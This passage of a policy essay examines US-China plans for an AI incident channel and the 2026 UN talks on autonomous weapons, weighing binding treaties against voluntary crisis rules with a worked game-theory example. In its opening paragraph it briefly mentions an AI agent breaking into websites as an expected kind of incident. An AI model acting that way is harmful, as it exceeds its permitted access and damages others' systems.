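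The experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mostly expected the channel to deal with software incidents, such as an AI agent breaking into websites or a cyberattack shutting down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, said that each government would first have to make its own companies report such incidents. A navy can learn that its autonomous boat has fired without a company's report, but it still needs to know whom to call. Unless the two governments explicitly include military incidents, officials could spend the first hour after a shot arguing over whether to use this channel or an existing military one.

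The talks may extend to weapons, though the evidence is slight. American officials said in Geneva that Trump and Xi had discussed the need for human control of autonomous weapons at the Asia-Pacific summit in November, according to RBC-Ukraine's summary of reporting by The Guardian. Such a discussion does not give captains on each side a procedure to follow.

### Two years to elaborate an instrument

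In October 2026, 163 states voted at the United Nations for negotiations on autonomous weapons. Five voted against (the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea) and nine abstained, including China, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. The review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. It works by consensus, so any of the convention's 128 parties can block a decision.

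Russia held up the agenda on the first day. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold, who works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, says the text weakened during the last night. At about 2 a.m., the draft still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3.30, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions were gone.

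The result still goes further than the previous mandate, which asked experts to formulate only "a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). Anews reported that the experts now have two years to develop the instrument itself and to recommend whether it should be binding. Washington had proposed non-binding guidelines on a five-year timetable, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*.

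Positions on binding rules do not strictly follow alliances. RBC-Ukraine's summary lists Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the states that preferred a non-binding text, and China among those willing to support a new protocol. It also lists France and Germany among the states that preferred a non-binding text, while IBTimes UK says both demanded a timetable for binding rules.

### Lawful shots that start wars

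The Geneva talks concern humanitarian law, the part of the laws of war that protects civilians and limits suffering. The conference president, Julien Thoni, described the task as clarifying which weapons that law prohibits and which ones states can regulate, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Complying with that law would not necessarily prevent a crisis. Blue's boat might correctly identify a Red warship, sink it without harming any civilians and still start a war. A peacetime rule that keeps patrol boats 2 km apart to prevent such incidents would not protect fishermen once a war had begun.

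The International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people, and to restrict the rest. A predictable autonomous boat that attacks only warships could remain legal under those rules, so even a strong treaty might leave the strait dangerous.

The two kinds of rule overlap in places. Predictable weapons are less likely to hit civilians and easier for a rival to understand. Traceability, the ability to reconstruct what a system did and why, helps courts assign responsibility and would help Blue support a claim that its boat malfunctioned. Negotiators removed both predictability and traceability from the September expert report, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

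### Whether a promise has to be binding

Those who favour voluntary measures can point out that the states with the most advanced weapons won't accept binding limits, and that any one of them can block such limits in Geneva. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a Council on Foreign Relations panel that September's modest results may be close to the most that US-China relations can bear, VOA reported. Crisis rules also have an advantage over bans, because a navy can keep its distance without giving up a weapon. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* restates the case for such measures in 2026.

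Those who want a treaty reply that states abandon voluntary promises when they become inconvenient. The United States endorsed the summit text in 2024 and refused the next one in 2026, after a change of government. The 1972 agreement, which was binding, has outlasted the Soviet Union. In Geneva, Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch rejected the American five-year plan, arguing that states can agree on a treaty in 15 months.

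But states can also abandon legal rules in war. For centuries, prize law regulated which ships a navy could attack and how it had to treat their crews. Submarines in the First World War could follow those rules only by surfacing, which exposed them to attack, and this led to unrestricted submarine warfare. Horowitz and Scharre conclude that the best rules are those a state would harm its own interests by breaking.

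An invented example illustrates how much legal force might add. Suppose keeping a rule is worth 1 to Red each month until war comes, while breaking it by surprise is worth 6 once and ends the agreement. If the chance of war is 1% a month, peace lasts 100 months on average, so Red keeps the rule. If the chance is 50%, peace lasts only two months on average, so Red breaks it. Red switches to breaking the rule when the chance passes about 17%. If the rule were in a treaty, and sanctions and lost trust reduced the gain from breaking it by 3, Red would switch at about 33%. Red would then keep the rule through a worse crisis, but not through one in which war seemed almost certain.

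The treaty's supporters could leave the CCW and write binding rules without Russia or the United States. That would avoid the veto, but the treaty would bind only the states that joined. Hiebert similarly proposes that middle powers develop a voluntary code now and preserve it until the military powers see its value. Either text could help Green and Blue operate together, since allies also need to know one another's rules. In the strait, Blue would still need Red's agreement on how far apart the boats should stay.
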